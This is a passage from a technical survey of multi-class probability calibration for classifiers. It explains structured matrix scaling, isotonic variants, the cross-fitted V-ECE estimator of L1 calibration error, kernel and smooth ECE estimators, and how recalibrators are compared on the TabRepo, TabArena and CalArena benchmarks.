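Dirichlet calibration did best with naive Bayes, where the version with the ordinary penalty had an average rank of 1.4. One-versus-rest isotonic regression ranked first for decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Average ranks do not show how large the differences were. The experiment also predates most of the classifiers that now perform best on tabular data.

### Structured matrix scaling

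*Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* uses temperature scaling as the starting point and allows departures from it only as far as the data support them. The first step is ordinary temperature scaling, which brings the logits of overconfident and underconfident classifiers to a similar scale. Without it, the same penalty would be stricter for some classifiers than for others. The second step fits new logits of the form

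(1 + vⱼ)zⱼ + Σ mⱼₗzₗ + bⱼ,

where the sum runs over all classes l other than j. With the default settings, the fit minimises

mean log loss + (k/n) Σ vⱼ² + (k/n) Σ bⱼ² + (k(k − 1)/n) Σ mⱼₗ².

If every v, m and b is zero, the result is temperature scaling. Allowing v and b to vary gives vector scaling, and allowing m to vary as well gives matrix scaling. The penalty on each off-diagonal weight is k − 1 times as strong as the penalty on a diagonal one, and all the penalties are proportional to 1/n.

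Temperature scaling makes the logits smaller, so the off-diagonal weight needed in the cat and dog example is 0.71. Its penalty is 6 × 0.71²/n, or about 3/n. With 100 calibration cases the penalty is 0.03, nearly as much as the 0.034 that the full correction would save in log loss, so the fit would make only part of the correction. With 10,000 cases the penalty is 0.0003, and the fit would make almost all of the correction.

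The penalties are equivalent to a normal prior on each parameter. For 26 classes, the prior standard deviation is about 0.14 for a diagonal adjustment and 0.03 for an off-diagonal weight. Choosing k and k(k − 1) therefore amounts to expecting individual interactions between classes to be small when there are many classes.

Dirichlet calibration is one setting of the same family. In the general version, the penalty on a group of parameters is

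strength × (number of parameters in the group)^ρ / n^τ × sum of their squares.

The defaults above use ρ = 1, τ = 1 and a strength of 1 for all three groups. The penalties of Kull and colleagues correspond to ρ = −1 and τ = 0, with no penalty on the diagonal, strength λ for the off-diagonal weights and strength μ for the intercepts. Dirichlet calibration also omits the first step and uses the raw log probabilities. The table compares the multipliers of the squared parameters for 26 classes and 1,000 calibration cases.

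| Parameters | Structured matrix scaling | Dirichlet calibration with λ = μ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.026 | 0 |
| Off-diagonal | 0.65 | 0.0000015 |
| Intercepts | 0.026 | 0.000038 |

With ρ = −1, the penalty on each weight becomes weaker as the number of classes grows, even though more classes increase the risk of overfitting. The settings selected by a search on 33 tabular datasets generally had positive values of ρ. On 32 other datasets, these settings did about as well as the defaults, so the researchers kept the defaults.

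Results for one 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100 show how much the penalties matter. The two tuned results are from Kull and colleagues, and the others are from *Structured Matrix Scaling*, which used the same network outputs.

| Recalibrator | Change in test log loss |
|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | −0.961 |
| Matrix scaling, no penalty | +28.98 |
| Dirichlet calibration, λ = μ = 0.001 | +1.08 |
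| Dirichlet calibration, tuned λ and μ | −0.958 |
| Matrix scaling, tuned λ and μ | −0.966 |
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.970 |

Dirichlet calibration with fixed penalties performed poorly mostly because of the choice of λ and μ, since tuning them removes the problem. *Structured Matrix Scaling* kept them fixed because fitting was slow; its own method was roughly 70 times faster on tabular data. The tuned results also contradict Guo and colleagues' prediction that regularisation could not prevent overfitting with this many parameters.

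For this network, the best method improved on temperature scaling by only 0.009. For the much older LeNet, structured matrix scaling lowered the log loss by 0.273, compared with 0.134 for temperature scaling.

Matrix scaling would need about a million parameters for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the experiments on that dataset covered only temperature and vector scaling. For a 161-layer DenseNet, vector scaling raised the log loss by 0.007 without penalties and lowered it by 0.037 with them. Temperature scaling lowered it by 0.035.

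The argument for quadratic scaling also applies to more than two classes. With normally distributed logits, matrix scaling has the right form only if all classes have the same covariances. Otherwise the correct formula also contains squares and products of the logits, which brings the number of parameters for k classes to k³ + k² + k, or 18,278 for 26 classes. *Structured Matrix Scaling* does not test this version, in order to keep the number of parameters manageable.

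### Isotonic regression for whole vectors

Arad and Rosset keep the flexibility of isotonic regression but include the division by the sum in the fit. One of their methods applies the same increasing function to the scores of all classes, divides the results by their sum, and chooses the function that minimizes the log loss of the resulting probabilities. Using one function for all classes provides more data for each part of the curve and preserves the order of the classes within each case. This method had the best average rank by log loss on five of their seven datasets, while temperature scaling did best on one and matrix scaling on the other. The comparison did not include Dirichlet calibration.

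A shared function cannot correct a confusion between two particular classes. In the cat and dog example, it must map both scores of 0.1 in the second vector to the same value, and its best fit is identical to temperature scaling.

*Brenier Isotonic Regression* (Bao, Eshraghi and Wang, 2026) instead extends the idea of an increasing function to vectors. With one variable, pairing inputs and outputs in increasing order minimises the total squared distance between them. The method likewise requires that no reshuffling of the corrected vectors among the cases would lower their total squared distance to the original vectors. With one variable, it is the same as ordinary isotonic regression.

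Bao and colleagues fit it by choosing a set of output vectors, matching them to the calibration cases at the lowest total distance, and adjusting the outputs to reduce the squared error against the labels. The true frequencies in the cat and dog example satisfy the condition, so this method could recover them. Matching time grows with the cube of the number of cases, so a faster version limits the number of different output vectors.

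### Sample guarantees and other objectives

Full calibration is hard to guarantee because the number of possible bins grows very quickly with the number of classes. *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓₚ Error* (Bairaktari and Nguyen, 2025) avoids part of this problem by changing the error measure. For each bin and class, the new measure multiplies the absolute value of the average gap by the bin's share of cases. It then raises these products to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the binned L1 error, and as p grows the measure approaches the largest single product.

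When p is above 1, bins with very few cases add little to the error. Suppose there are a million equally common bins and one class has a gap of 0.5 in each. That class contributes 0.5 to the error for p = 1 but only 0.0005 for p = 2. The algorithm can therefore concentrate on the larger bins. It repeatedly finds a group of bins with a large error, corrects the score for one class, and moves the result to the nearest valid probability vector. If two groups then round to the same vector, it merges them.

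For an error of at most ε, the number of cases required is of order

(2^(1/(p − 1)) / ε^(p/(p − 1)))²,

apart from logarithmic factors, and the number of classes enters only through a logarithm. For ε = 0.05, the formula gives 640,000 for p = 2 and about a billion for p = 1.5. It becomes infinite as p approaches 1, so there is no such guarantee for the L1 error. The algorithm also nearly preserves the squared error of the original classifier, which rules out the trivial solution of giving every case the same vector.

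Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, argue that fitting recalibrators with log loss or the Brier score is prone to overfitting and leaves the calibration error uncontrolled. They instead derive a training objective from a definition of calibration that allows a bounded error, and they report lower calibration errors than earlier methods on standard benchmarks. The results for structured matrix scaling suggest that penalising the parameters can prevent much of the overfitting with log loss.

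## Estimating the L1 error by recalibrating held-out predictions

We can also use a recalibrator to measure miscalibration. If it lowers the loss on new cases, the original scores were miscalibrated, and the size of the drop indicates by how much. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* used this idea in 2021, measuring miscalibration by the drop in the Brier score after isotonic regression.

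### Calibration error as avoidable loss

In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues prove that for any proper scoring rule and any number of classes,

calibration error = loss of f − lowest loss of g(f) over all recalibrators g.

For the Brier score, this follows from the decomposition into calibration and refinement error. Cases with a true frequency of C and a corrected score of g have an expected loss of (g − C)² + C(1 − C), so the best correction is g = C, which leaves only the refinement error. For other proper rules, the rule's divergence replaces (g − C)².

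For the spam filter with scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the average log loss is 0.645. Replacing the scores with the true frequencies, 0.75 and 0.30, lowers it to 0.591. The difference, 0.054, is the Kullback–Leibler calibration error.

On real data the best recalibrator is unknown, so we fit one and compare the losses before and after applying it. The comparison misses any miscalibration that the fitted recalibrator cannot correct.

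### A loss that depends on the score

The identity does not cover the L1 error, because no proper scoring rule has the L1 error as its calibration term. Every proper rule for two classes comes from a concave curve H. The loss for reporting z is the height at Y of the line that touches the curve at z:

H(z) + H′(z)(Y − z).

The calibration term is the vertical distance at C between the curve of H and its tangent at f(X). For the Brier score, H(z) = z(1 − z), so this distance is (f(X) − C)².

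No single concave curve can produce the distance |f(X) − C|, because it would need a corner at every score.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *A Variational Estimator for Lp Calibration Errors*, solve this by using a different curve for each score, H(z) = −|z − f(X)|, whose corner is at that score. They call the estimator V-ECE, which is also the title of the paper's later version. The idea comes from *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025), which used it for the related problem of checking whether prediction sets contain the true answer equally often for all kinds of input.

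Away from the corner, the slope of the curve is −sign(z − f(X)), so the loss is

−|z − f(X)| − sign(z − f(X))(Y − z) = −sign(z − f(X))(Y − f(X)).

At the corner itself, Berta, Braun and colleagues set the slope to zero, so the original score always has a loss of zero. The drop in loss after recalibration is then the average of

sign(g(f(X)) − f(X)) × (Y − f(X)).

The second factor is the residual, the label minus the score. The recalibrator determines only its sign in the average.

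Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 cases a score of 0.9, and 800 of them are positive. The residual is 0.1 for each positive case and −0.9 for each negative one, so the residuals sum to 80 − 180 = −100 and average −0.10. If g maps 0.9 to a lower value, the sign is negative and the estimate is +0.10, which is the true gap. If g maps 0.9 to a higher value, the estimate is −0.10. The table compares this estimate with the drop in the Brier score, which estimates the squared calibration error, here 0.01.

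| Value of g at 0.9 | Estimate of the L1 error | Estimate of the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.0300 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.0019 |
| 0.95 | −0.10 | −0.0125 |

With more than two classes, the L1 version sums the signed residuals over all classes. The Euclidean version takes the component of the residual vector in the direction in which g moved the scores. Another version ignores gaps below a tolerance τ by counting only the cases whose scores g moves by more than τ and subtracting τ from each signed residual. All these measures can use the same fitted recalibrator.

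V-ECE can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence. The overconfidence estimate uses only the cases where g lowers a score above 0.5 or raises one below 0.5, and the underconfidence estimate uses the cases where g moves the score the other way. In a simulation with both kinds of error and a true L1 error of 0.128, the two estimates averaged 0.062 and 0.063.

### Why held-out cases give a lower bound

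V-ECE uses cross-fitting, so that no case influences the recalibrator that determines its sign:

1. Divide the labelled test cases into five folds.
2. For each fold, fit a recalibrator to the scores and labels in the other four.
3. Compute the signed residual of every case in the fold.
4. Average the signed residuals over all the cases, and replace a negative result with zero.

Before the replacement in the last step, the expected estimate is never above the true L1 error. The label of a case with score f(X) does not influence g, so the expected residual is C − f(X) whichever side of the score g is on. The expected signed residual is therefore |f(X) − C| if g is on the same side of the score as C, −|f(X) − C| if it is on the other side, and zero if g leaves the score unchanged. None of these exceeds |f(X) − C|, so the average over all cases cannot exceed the L1 error. The proof requires independent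 cases from the same population, but no assumption about the calibration curve or the recalibrator.

The proof fails if the recalibrator g is fitted to the same labels used for the estimate. Suppose a classifier gives 100 cases a score of 0.5, which is their true probability of being positive, and 55 of them happen to be positive. A recalibrator fitted to these cases would raise the score to 0.55, and the estimate on the same cases would be 0.05, although the true calibration error is zero. On new cases, the expected average residual is zero whether g is above or below 0.5.

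The binned estimate is a special case of this in-sample calculation. The recalibrator of Kängsepp and colleagues adds each bin's observed gap to the scores in that bin. The signed residuals in a bin then average to the absolute gap, and the total is the binned estimate. V-ECE avoids the binned estimate's upward bias by using held-out cases, and can use a recalibrator with a more realistic shape.

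Berta and colleagues tested cross-fitting in simulations with isotonic regression as the recalibrator. The scores were calibrated, overconfident or 0.02 too low. The average estimate stayed below the true error with cross-fitting, but the estimates were too high without it, especially for small samples and well-calibrated scores. An estimate with 15 bins also tended to be too high.

A single estimate can still exceed the true error by chance, because the guarantee applies only to the average over repeated samples. The upper bounds of Ciosek and colleagues hold with a chosen probability, but they require either an assumption about the curve or added noise.

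Replacing negative estimates with zero never makes an individual estimate less accurate, since the true error cannot be negative, but it raises the average and so slightly weakens the guarantee. Berta and colleagues prove that the average can then exceed the true error by at most one standard deviation of the original estimate. For a calibrated classifier with 1,000 evenly spread scores, this standard deviation is roughly 0.013 to 0.02. The average after the replacement is below 0.01, compared with about 0.038 for the binned estimate with 15 bins.

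Replacing a negative estimate with zero has to come after averaging over the folds. If it were done in each fold first, negative results could no longer offset positive ones from other folds, and the upward bias would be larger.

### Only the side of the score matters

For two classes, the expected shortfall of V-ECE is an average over all cases. A case contributes 2|f(X) − C| if g falls on the wrong side of the score, |f(X) − C| if g leaves the score unchanged, and zero otherwise. A recalibrator is most likely to put g on the wrong side where |f(X) − C| is small, and mistakes there add little to the shortfall. For the squared error, the shortfall is the average of (g − C)², so every inaccuracy in g adds to it.

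A poor recalibrator can therefore give a good estimate of the L1 error. For example, a classifier that gives scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 equally often, with true frequencies of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.75, has an L1 error of 0.05. Temperature scaling moves the scores to 0.175, 0.50 and 0.825, which leaves the L1 error at 0.05. But it moves 0.9 in the right direction, and moving 0.1 doesn't change the estimate on average because that score was already correct. V-ECE with temperature scaling would therefore average exactly 0.05. The drop in the Brier score would equal only half of the squared calibration error.

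Similarly, temperature scaling raises the L1 error of the cat, dog and bird classifier from 0.12 to 0.173. When V-ECE uses it as the recalibrator, the expected estimate is 0.107, or 89% of the original error, because temperature scaling's only mistake is to raise the bird score in the second vector. It recovers only 22% of the squared error.

Suppose the *CalArena* model, which is overconfident at 0.6 and underconfident at 0.9, gives each score half the time. Its L1 error is then 0.095, but V-ECE with temperature scaling misses nearly all of it. Any temperature above 1 lowers both scores, so the expected estimate is (0.10 − 0.09)/2 = 0.005, while a temperature below 1 raises both and gives −0.005. Detecting this kind of miscalibration requires a recalibrator that can move the two scores in opposite directions.

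### The recommended recalibrator

Berta and colleagues recommend temperature scaling followed by boosted trees. For each of the five folds, the procedure is as follows:

1. Fit temperature scaling to the other four folds.
2. Split those four folds into eight parts. For each part, train CatBoost on the remaining seven, with the original scores as its only inputs and the temperature-scaled logits as its starting point.
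3. Stop adding trees when 20 in a row have failed to lower the log loss on the part left out, or after 100 trees.
4. Average the probabilities from the eight CatBoost models to get the corrected scores for the held-out fold.

If the trees cannot improve the log loss, the result stays close to temperature scaling. Otherwise, they can add corrections of almost any shape, including interactions between classes. One estimate requires 40 CatBoost models and took about 1.6 seconds per 1,000 cases for two classes on a laptop, compared with about 3 milliseconds for beta calibration.

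To choose the recalibrator, Berta and colleagues compared several on 149 two-class and 150 multiclass classifiers with real labels. The true errors were unknown, but cross-fitted estimates are too low on average, so a recalibrator that gives higher estimates is probably closer to the truth. The table gives each recalibrator's average rank for the L1 error, where rank 1 is the highest estimate. The two columns compare different sets of recalibrators.

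| Recalibrator | Two classes | More classes |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling and CatBoost | 3.15 | 2.01 |
| Beta calibration | 3.29 | – |
| Quadratic scaling | 3.32 | – |
| Isotonic regression | 3.52 | – |
| Equal-width histogram binning | 3.67 | – |
| Equal-mass histogram binning | 4.06 | – |
| Structured matrix scaling | – | 2.42 |
| Temperature scaling | – | 2.84 |

For two classes the differences are small. Equal-width binning gave the highest estimate for 23% of classifiers, compared with 19% for CatBoost, but it did badly on many others. Anyone using V-ECE should still choose the recalibrator in advance, because reporting the highest of several estimates from the same test set would favour those that were too high by chance, and the result would no longer be a lower bound on average.

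An earlier version of the paper also tested pretrained networks. For the Euclidean error with more than two classes, TabICLv2 recovered on average 73% of the highest estimate from any method, compared with 62% for CatBoost started from the original logits. Berta and colleagues did not make TabICLv2 the default because it ran on a graphics processor.

### Kernel estimators

*A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator* (Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko, 2022) estimates the calibration curve without bins. The estimate at each case's score is a kernel-weighted average of the other cases' labels. The estimated L1 error is the average absolute difference between the scores and these averages.

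For two classes, the weight at score z of a case with score u is the beta density at z with parameters u/h + 1 and (1 − u)/h + 1. The bandwidth h controls how widely the weight spreads around u. With u = 0.6 and h = 0.05, the density peaks at 0.6 and has a standard deviation of about 0.10. Unlike a normal density, it puts no weight outside the range from 0 to 1.

With more than two classes, a Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta distribution, so the method can estimate the error of the whole score vector without binning the vectors. Popordanoska and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true error as the sample grows and h shrinks, if the scores have a sufficiently smooth density. The computing time grows with the square of the number of cases. The estimate changes smoothly with the scores, so developers can add it to the training loss as a penalty. *Consistent and Asymptotically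 Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (2023) extends the method to the calibration terms of proper scoring rules, including the Kullback–Leibler version.

The estimate depends heavily on the bandwidth h. If h is very small, the estimated curve at each score is the label of the nearest other case. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with a score of p, the average absolute difference between p and such a label is 2p(1 − p). If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the estimated L1 error would then be 1/3 instead of zero.

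Popordanoska and colleagues choose the bandwidth that best predicts where the scores lie, a rule that ignores the labels. Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026) find in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* that this rule tends to choose bandwidths that are too small. Random variation in the estimated curve then looks like miscalibration and biases the error estimate upwards.

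Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative called risk alignment. Let Ĉ be the kernel estimate of the calibration curve at a case's score. The variance of Ĉ raises the estimated squared calibration error, (Ĉ − f(X))², and lowers the estimated refinement error, Ĉ(1 − Ĉ), by the same amount, so the variance cancels in their sum. Risk alignment chooses the bandwidth that brings this sum closest to the actual squared loss, (Y − f(X))², across all cases.

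For two classes, a little algebra shows what the rule does. The difference between the sum and the actual loss is

(1 − 2f(X))(Ĉ − Y).

If we measure closeness by the squared difference, the rule chooses the bandwidth whose curve best predicts the labels of left-out cases, giving little weight to cases with scores near 0.5. This penalises a curve that follows individual labels too closely. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, this rule gave more accurate calibration estimates than the earlier one.

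### Smooth ECE

In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) smooth the residuals Y − f(X) instead of the labels. At each point t between 0 and 1, they average the residuals of all cases, weighted by a normal density of width σ around t. They reflect the density at 0 and 1 so that no weight falls outside this range. They then integrate the absolute value of this average over t.

The result falls as σ grows, because more residuals of opposite sign cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the σ that equals the result. There is exactly one such value, and a simple search finds it, so the user doesn't have to set σ.

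In the example with two inputs scored 0.499 and 0.501, the L1 error is 0.499 but the smooth ECE is about 0.02, because a density of width 0.02 mixes the two inputs almost completely. Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that the smooth ECE always lies between half the distance from calibration and twice the square root of that distance. The smooth ECE is also never above the L1 error if we compute both for the whole population.

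A small smooth ECE therefore does not imply a small L1 error. But if the curve's slope is bounded, *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error* (2025) gives an upper bound on the L1 error proportional to the square root of the related smooth calibration error.

With finite data, the smooth ECE can exceed the L1 error because the residuals include chance variation. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with 1,000 evenly spread scores, a normal approximation gives an average smooth ECE of about 0.03, close to the 0.038 for the estimate with 15 bins.

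### A comparison with known true errors

To compare these estimators, Berta and colleagues needed realistic scores with a known calibration curve. They took eight classifiers for each of 22 two-class and 21 multiclass datasets from TabRepo, a collection of stored predictions on tabular data, for a total of 176 two-class and 168 multiclass classifiers.

For each classifier, they fitted TabICLv2 to the scores and labels of at most 10,000 calibration cases. They treated its predictions at the test scores as the true frequencies and drew three sets of artificial test labels from those frequencies. The test sets had about 900 to 10,000 cases. The median true L1 error was 0.012 for two classes and 0.057 for more than two.

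They tested 17 estimators for two classes, one of which estimates only the squared error, and five for more than two. In the main text, they report that the default V-ECE had a median ratio of estimated to true L1 error of 0.84 for two classes and 0.72 for more than two. The figures in the appendix tables differ slightly (0.70 rather than 0.72, for example), and the table below uses the appendix figures. Total error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the true values.

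| Estimator | Total error | Median ratio to the truth | Estimates above the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two classes** | | | |
| V-ECE, beta calibration | 22% | 0.84 | 24% |
| V-ECE, quadratic scaling | 22% | 0.82 | 19% |
| V-ECE, default | 22% | 0.84 | 27% |
| 15 equal-mass bins | 28% | 1.21 | 75% |
| V-ECE, temperature scaling | 32% | 0.71 | 20% |
| 15 equal-width bins | 34% | 1.33 | 88% |
| Isotonic regression, in-sample | 34% | 1.40 | 93% |
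| Smooth ECE | 37% | 1.43 | 87% |
| Kernel estimator | 88% | 2.20 | 97% |
| **More than two classes** | | | |
| V-ECE, default | 26% | 0.70 | 2% |
| V-ECE, structured matrix scaling | 37% | 0.64 | 2% |
| V-ECE, temperature scaling | 44% | 0.63 | 2% |
| V-ECE, kernel recalibrator | 44% | 0.46 | 1% |
| Kernel estimator | 111% | 2.31 | 98% |

V-ECE usually underestimated the L1 error, whereas the in-sample estimators, which are fitted to the evaluation cases, usually overestimated it. According to the main text, the versions of V-ECE overestimated the two-class L1 error for 13% to 34% of the sets of labels, and most in-sample estimators did so for 69% to 98%.

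For two classes, the version of V-ECE with beta calibration estimated the L1 error slightly but significantly more accurately than the default version in the main comparison, and it was hundreds of times faster. Its accuracy fits the theory, since a curve with three parameters is often enough to tell whether the true probability is above or below the score.

The ordinary binned estimate with 15 equal-mass bins was also statistically tied with the default V-ECE. For a typical true error of 0.012, median ratios of 0.84 and 1.21 correspond to estimates of 0.010 and 0.015, so the absolute difference is small. The choice depends partly on whether overestimating or underestimating the error is the worse mistake. V-ECE is better for showing that a classifier is miscalibrated, because binning can produce a positive estimate from chance alone. But a low V-ECE doesn't show that the error is small,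 because the recalibrator may have missed part of it.

With more than two classes, the default V-ECE was significantly more accurate than all four alternatives. Three of these were versions of V-ECE with other recalibrators, so the kernel estimator was the only independent alternative. Berta and colleagues chose its bandwidth by the rule that Zhou and colleagues criticise, which probably explains part of its poor result. Using the same kernel curve as the recalibrator in V-ECE removed most of the overestimates but made the typical estimate less than half the true error. The comparison did not include risk alignment, so it does not show how well a kernel estimator with a better bandwidth would perform.

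The squared error was much harder to recover. In the main text, the default V-ECE was still the most accurate estimator, but its median ratio was 0.37 for two classes and 0.30 for more than two. The true squared errors are small, so even a slightly inaccurate recalibrator can lose most of the possible improvement in the Brier score.

### Ranking classifiers

An estimator that overestimates every classifier's error can still rank the classifiers correctly. Berta and colleagues therefore also ranked the eight classifiers on each dataset by estimated error and compared this ranking with the true one using rank correlation, which equals 1 when the two rankings are identical.

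According to the discussion in the appendix, the average correlations for the two-class L1 error were 0.73 for the smooth ECE, 0.72 for in-sample isotonic regression and 0.62 for the default V-ECE. The differences between V-ECE and the other two were significant. In the appendix table, all three correlations are slightly higher, and isotonic regression and equal-width bins each identified the best-calibrated classifier for 59% of the sets of labels, compared with 32% for V-ECE. Cross-fitting removes the upward bias but can add noise, because a recalibrator may choose the wrong side for one classifier and the right side for another.

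The upward bias is harmless for ranking classifiers only if it is similar for all of them. It may differ between recalibrators, because some merge scores or move them towards 0 and 1, and both changes affect how much of the estimate is due to chance. The test covered only the classifiers' original scores.

With more than two classes, V-ECE was the best estimator for ranking the classifiers. In the appendix's discussion, its average correlation for the L1 error is 0.82, and no other estimator has more than 0.73. But the comparison used only 21 datasets, and V-ECE's lead over V-ECE with structured matrix scaling was not significant for the L1 error.

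### How much the test depends on TabICL

The calibration curves treated as true in this comparison are estimates from TabICLv2. Berta and colleagues chose this model because it can represent curves of almost any shape without tuning, and because none of the tested estimators uses it. Estimating the curves with CatBoost would have favoured the default V-ECE.

TabICLv2 also fits some of the chance variation in the original labels, so the artificial truth includes that variation. The new labels are still consistent with the stated true error, because Berta and colleagues drew them from the same fitted curve. But the variation can make the curve rougher than a real one, and so harder for every estimator to recover.

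A rough calculation suggests that this matters for well-calibrated classifiers. Suppose we estimate the curve of a perfectly calibrated classifier by splitting 10,000 cases with evenly spread scores into ten groups and averaging the outcomes in each. The group averages would differ from the scores by about 0.31 × √(10/10,000) ≈ 0.01 on average, by the formula for the bias of the binned estimate. That is nearly as large as the median true error of 0.012 in the two-class test. TabICLv2 may smooth more or less, but some of the miscalibration that the estimators were meant to measure was probably noise from the fit.

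TabICLv2 might instead smooth away real irregularities, in which case the test would favour recalibrators with simple curves, such as beta calibration. The results may also differ for image or text classifiers, whose miscalibration can have other shapes. The eight classifiers on each dataset share the same cases, so their results are not independent, and Berta and colleagues describe the significance tests as only indicative.

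## How recalibrators are compared

A drop in the binned estimate of the L1 error after recalibration is weak evidence that the recalibrator worked, because the estimate's bias changes along with the scores. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, show that the upward bias grows as the test set shrinks, and grows faster for a better-calibrated classifier. Successful recalibration therefore increases the bias, so the estimate falls by less than the true error does.

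Suppose recalibration reduces the true gap in a bin from 0.05 to 0.02, and the true frequency there is close to 0.5. The normal approximation used earlier for chance gaps gives these expected values.

| Cases in the bin | Measured gap before | Measured gap after | Apparent improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0896 | 0.0814 | 0.0082 |
| 100 | 0.0583 | 0.0430 | 0.0153 |
| 2,500 | 0.0500 | 0.0202 | 0.0298 |

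With 25 cases, the estimate shows about a quarter of the true improvement of 0.03. Gruber and Buettner found the same pattern on image networks when they fitted each recalibrator once and varied only the size of the test set. The common estimators generally showed larger improvements on larger test sets, and on some small test sets they gave results suggesting that recalibration had made calibration worse.

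The bias can also make a harmful recalibrator look beneficial. For example, a perfectly calibrated two-class classifier might have evenly spread scores, and a recalibrator might replace every score below 0.5 with 0.25 and every score above 0.5 with 0.75. With 1,500 test cases and 15 equal-mass bins, the expected estimate for the original scores is 0.031. The new scores fill only two bins of 750 cases each, which makes chance gaps smaller and lowers the expected estimate to 0.013. The true L1 error is zero before and after recalibration, but the Brier score worsens from 0.167 to 0.188.

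A perfect estimator of the L1 error would not solve this second problem, since it would give both sets of scores a value of zero. It would also give zero to a constant prediction equal to the base rate.

### Post-hoc improvement

A proper scoring rule avoids both problems because no function of the scores can reduce the refinement error. The refinement error is the lowest expected loss that any function of the scores can reach. Applying a recalibrator g and then another function h is itself a function of the original scores, so the minimum for f already covers it. Therefore

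refinement error of g(f) ≥ refinement error of f.

A recalibrator g leaves the refinement error unchanged if it never maps two different scores to the same value, because the groups of cases that share a score then stay the same. If g merges two equally common groups with true frequencies of 0.5 and 0.7, their refinement error under the Brier score rises from 0.23 to 0.24.

The post-hoc improvement is the test loss before recalibration minus the test loss after it. On average over test sets, it equals

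(fall in calibration error) − (rise in refinement error).

Since the second term is never negative, the expected improvement can be positive only if the calibration error falls. For example, the three-score classifier with an L1 error of 0.07 has scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% and true frequencies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. One recalibrator changes the upper two scores to 0.52 and 0.75. Another replaces the lower two with their joint frequency, 0.3125, and changes 0.9 to 0.7.

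| Scores | L1 error | Calibration error (squared) | Refinement error | Brier score | Post-hoc improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.070 | 0.0110 | 0.1970 | 0.2080 | 0 |
| Upper two lowered | 0.016 | 0.0006 | 0.1970 | 0.1976 | +0.0104 |
| Lower two merged | 0 | 0 | 0.2139 | 0.2139 | −0.0059 |

By L1 error, the merging recalibrator is the better one, but it leaves the classifier with a worse Brier score than no recalibration.

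For a recalibrator fitted on data outside the test set, the measured improvement is unbiased at any test-set size, but it still has random error. In the example, the improvement of 0.0104 has a standard error of about 0.0024 with 1,000 test cases and 0.008 with 100, so a small test set could easily give a negative measured improvement.

The calibration error in this measure is the squared or Kullback–Leibler version, not the L1 error, and one can fall while the other rises. A positive post-hoc improvement therefore does not prove that the L1 error fell. For example, temperature scaling lowered the Brier score of the cat, dog and bird classifier by 0.004 but raised its L1 error.

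### Brier score or log loss

In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues rank recalibrators by how much they improve the Brier score, because the log loss can be infinite. A recalibrator can improve one of these losses and worsen the other. In the two-class experiments of *Structured Matrix Scaling*, isotonic regression lowered the average Brier score by 0.0025 but raised the average log loss by 0.091.

The Brier score hardly penalizes errors in small probabilities. The table shows the expected extra loss from two mistakes.

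| True frequency | Score | Extra Brier score | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |

Overstating a rare risk tenfold increases the Brier score by about a thirtieth as much as the mistake in the middle of the probability range does, but it increases the log loss by more than that mistake does. The log loss is therefore more informative for fraud or rare diseases, provided that no score is exactly 0 or 1.

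### TabRepo, TabArena and CalArena

A large comparison needs predictions from many classifiers on many datasets, and training them all takes a lot of computation. CalArena therefore reuses predictions that other researchers have stored. *TabRepo* (Salinas and Erickson, 2023) provides the predictions of 1,310 model configurations on 200 classification and regression datasets. It splits each dataset into ten parts and uses each of the first three in turn as a test set.

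Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) were more selective about the data in *TabArena*. They kept 51 of the 1,053 datasets they examined from earlier benchmarks, after removing duplicates, datasets derived from images or other non-tabular sources, and tasks where a random split into training and test data was inappropriate. These 51 have between 500 and 250,000 training cases. Thirty are two-class problems, eight have more classes, and the rest are regression problems.

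| Part of CalArena | Model types | Datasets | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo, two classes | 8 | 104 | 832 |
| TabRepo, more classes | 8 | 65 | 520 |
| TabArena, two classes | 11 | 30 | 314 |
| TabArena, more classes | 11 | 8 | 84 |

An experiment is one model type on one dataset. The eight TabRepo types are logistic regression, random forests, ExtraTrees (a more randomised kind of forest), three boosting methods (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and two neural networks. The TabArena types are eight pretrained networks, including TabICL and versions of TabPFN, and three networks trained from scratch on each dataset. Berta and colleagues chose models rated above 1300 on TabArena's leaderboard in April 2026, where a default random forest is rated 1000. A model rated 300 points above another should beat it about 85% of the time. Some models lack predictions for some datasets, so there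 are 314 and 84 TabArena experiments instead of 330 and 88. CalArena also contains 41 experiments on images.

For each experiment, Berta and colleagues use the model settings with the best validation score. With two classes, that score is the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the cases and so does not measure calibration. With more classes, it is the log loss, which penalises miscalibration. Selecting by AUROC may therefore leave more miscalibration for a recalibrator to correct in the two-class experiments.

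### Out-of-fold and held-out calibration data

Both repositories use out-of-fold predictions from eight-fold cross-validation as the calibration set. If 100 of a dataset's 1,000 cases are held out for testing, this gives 900 calibration cases, while each of the eight models still trains on almost 790.

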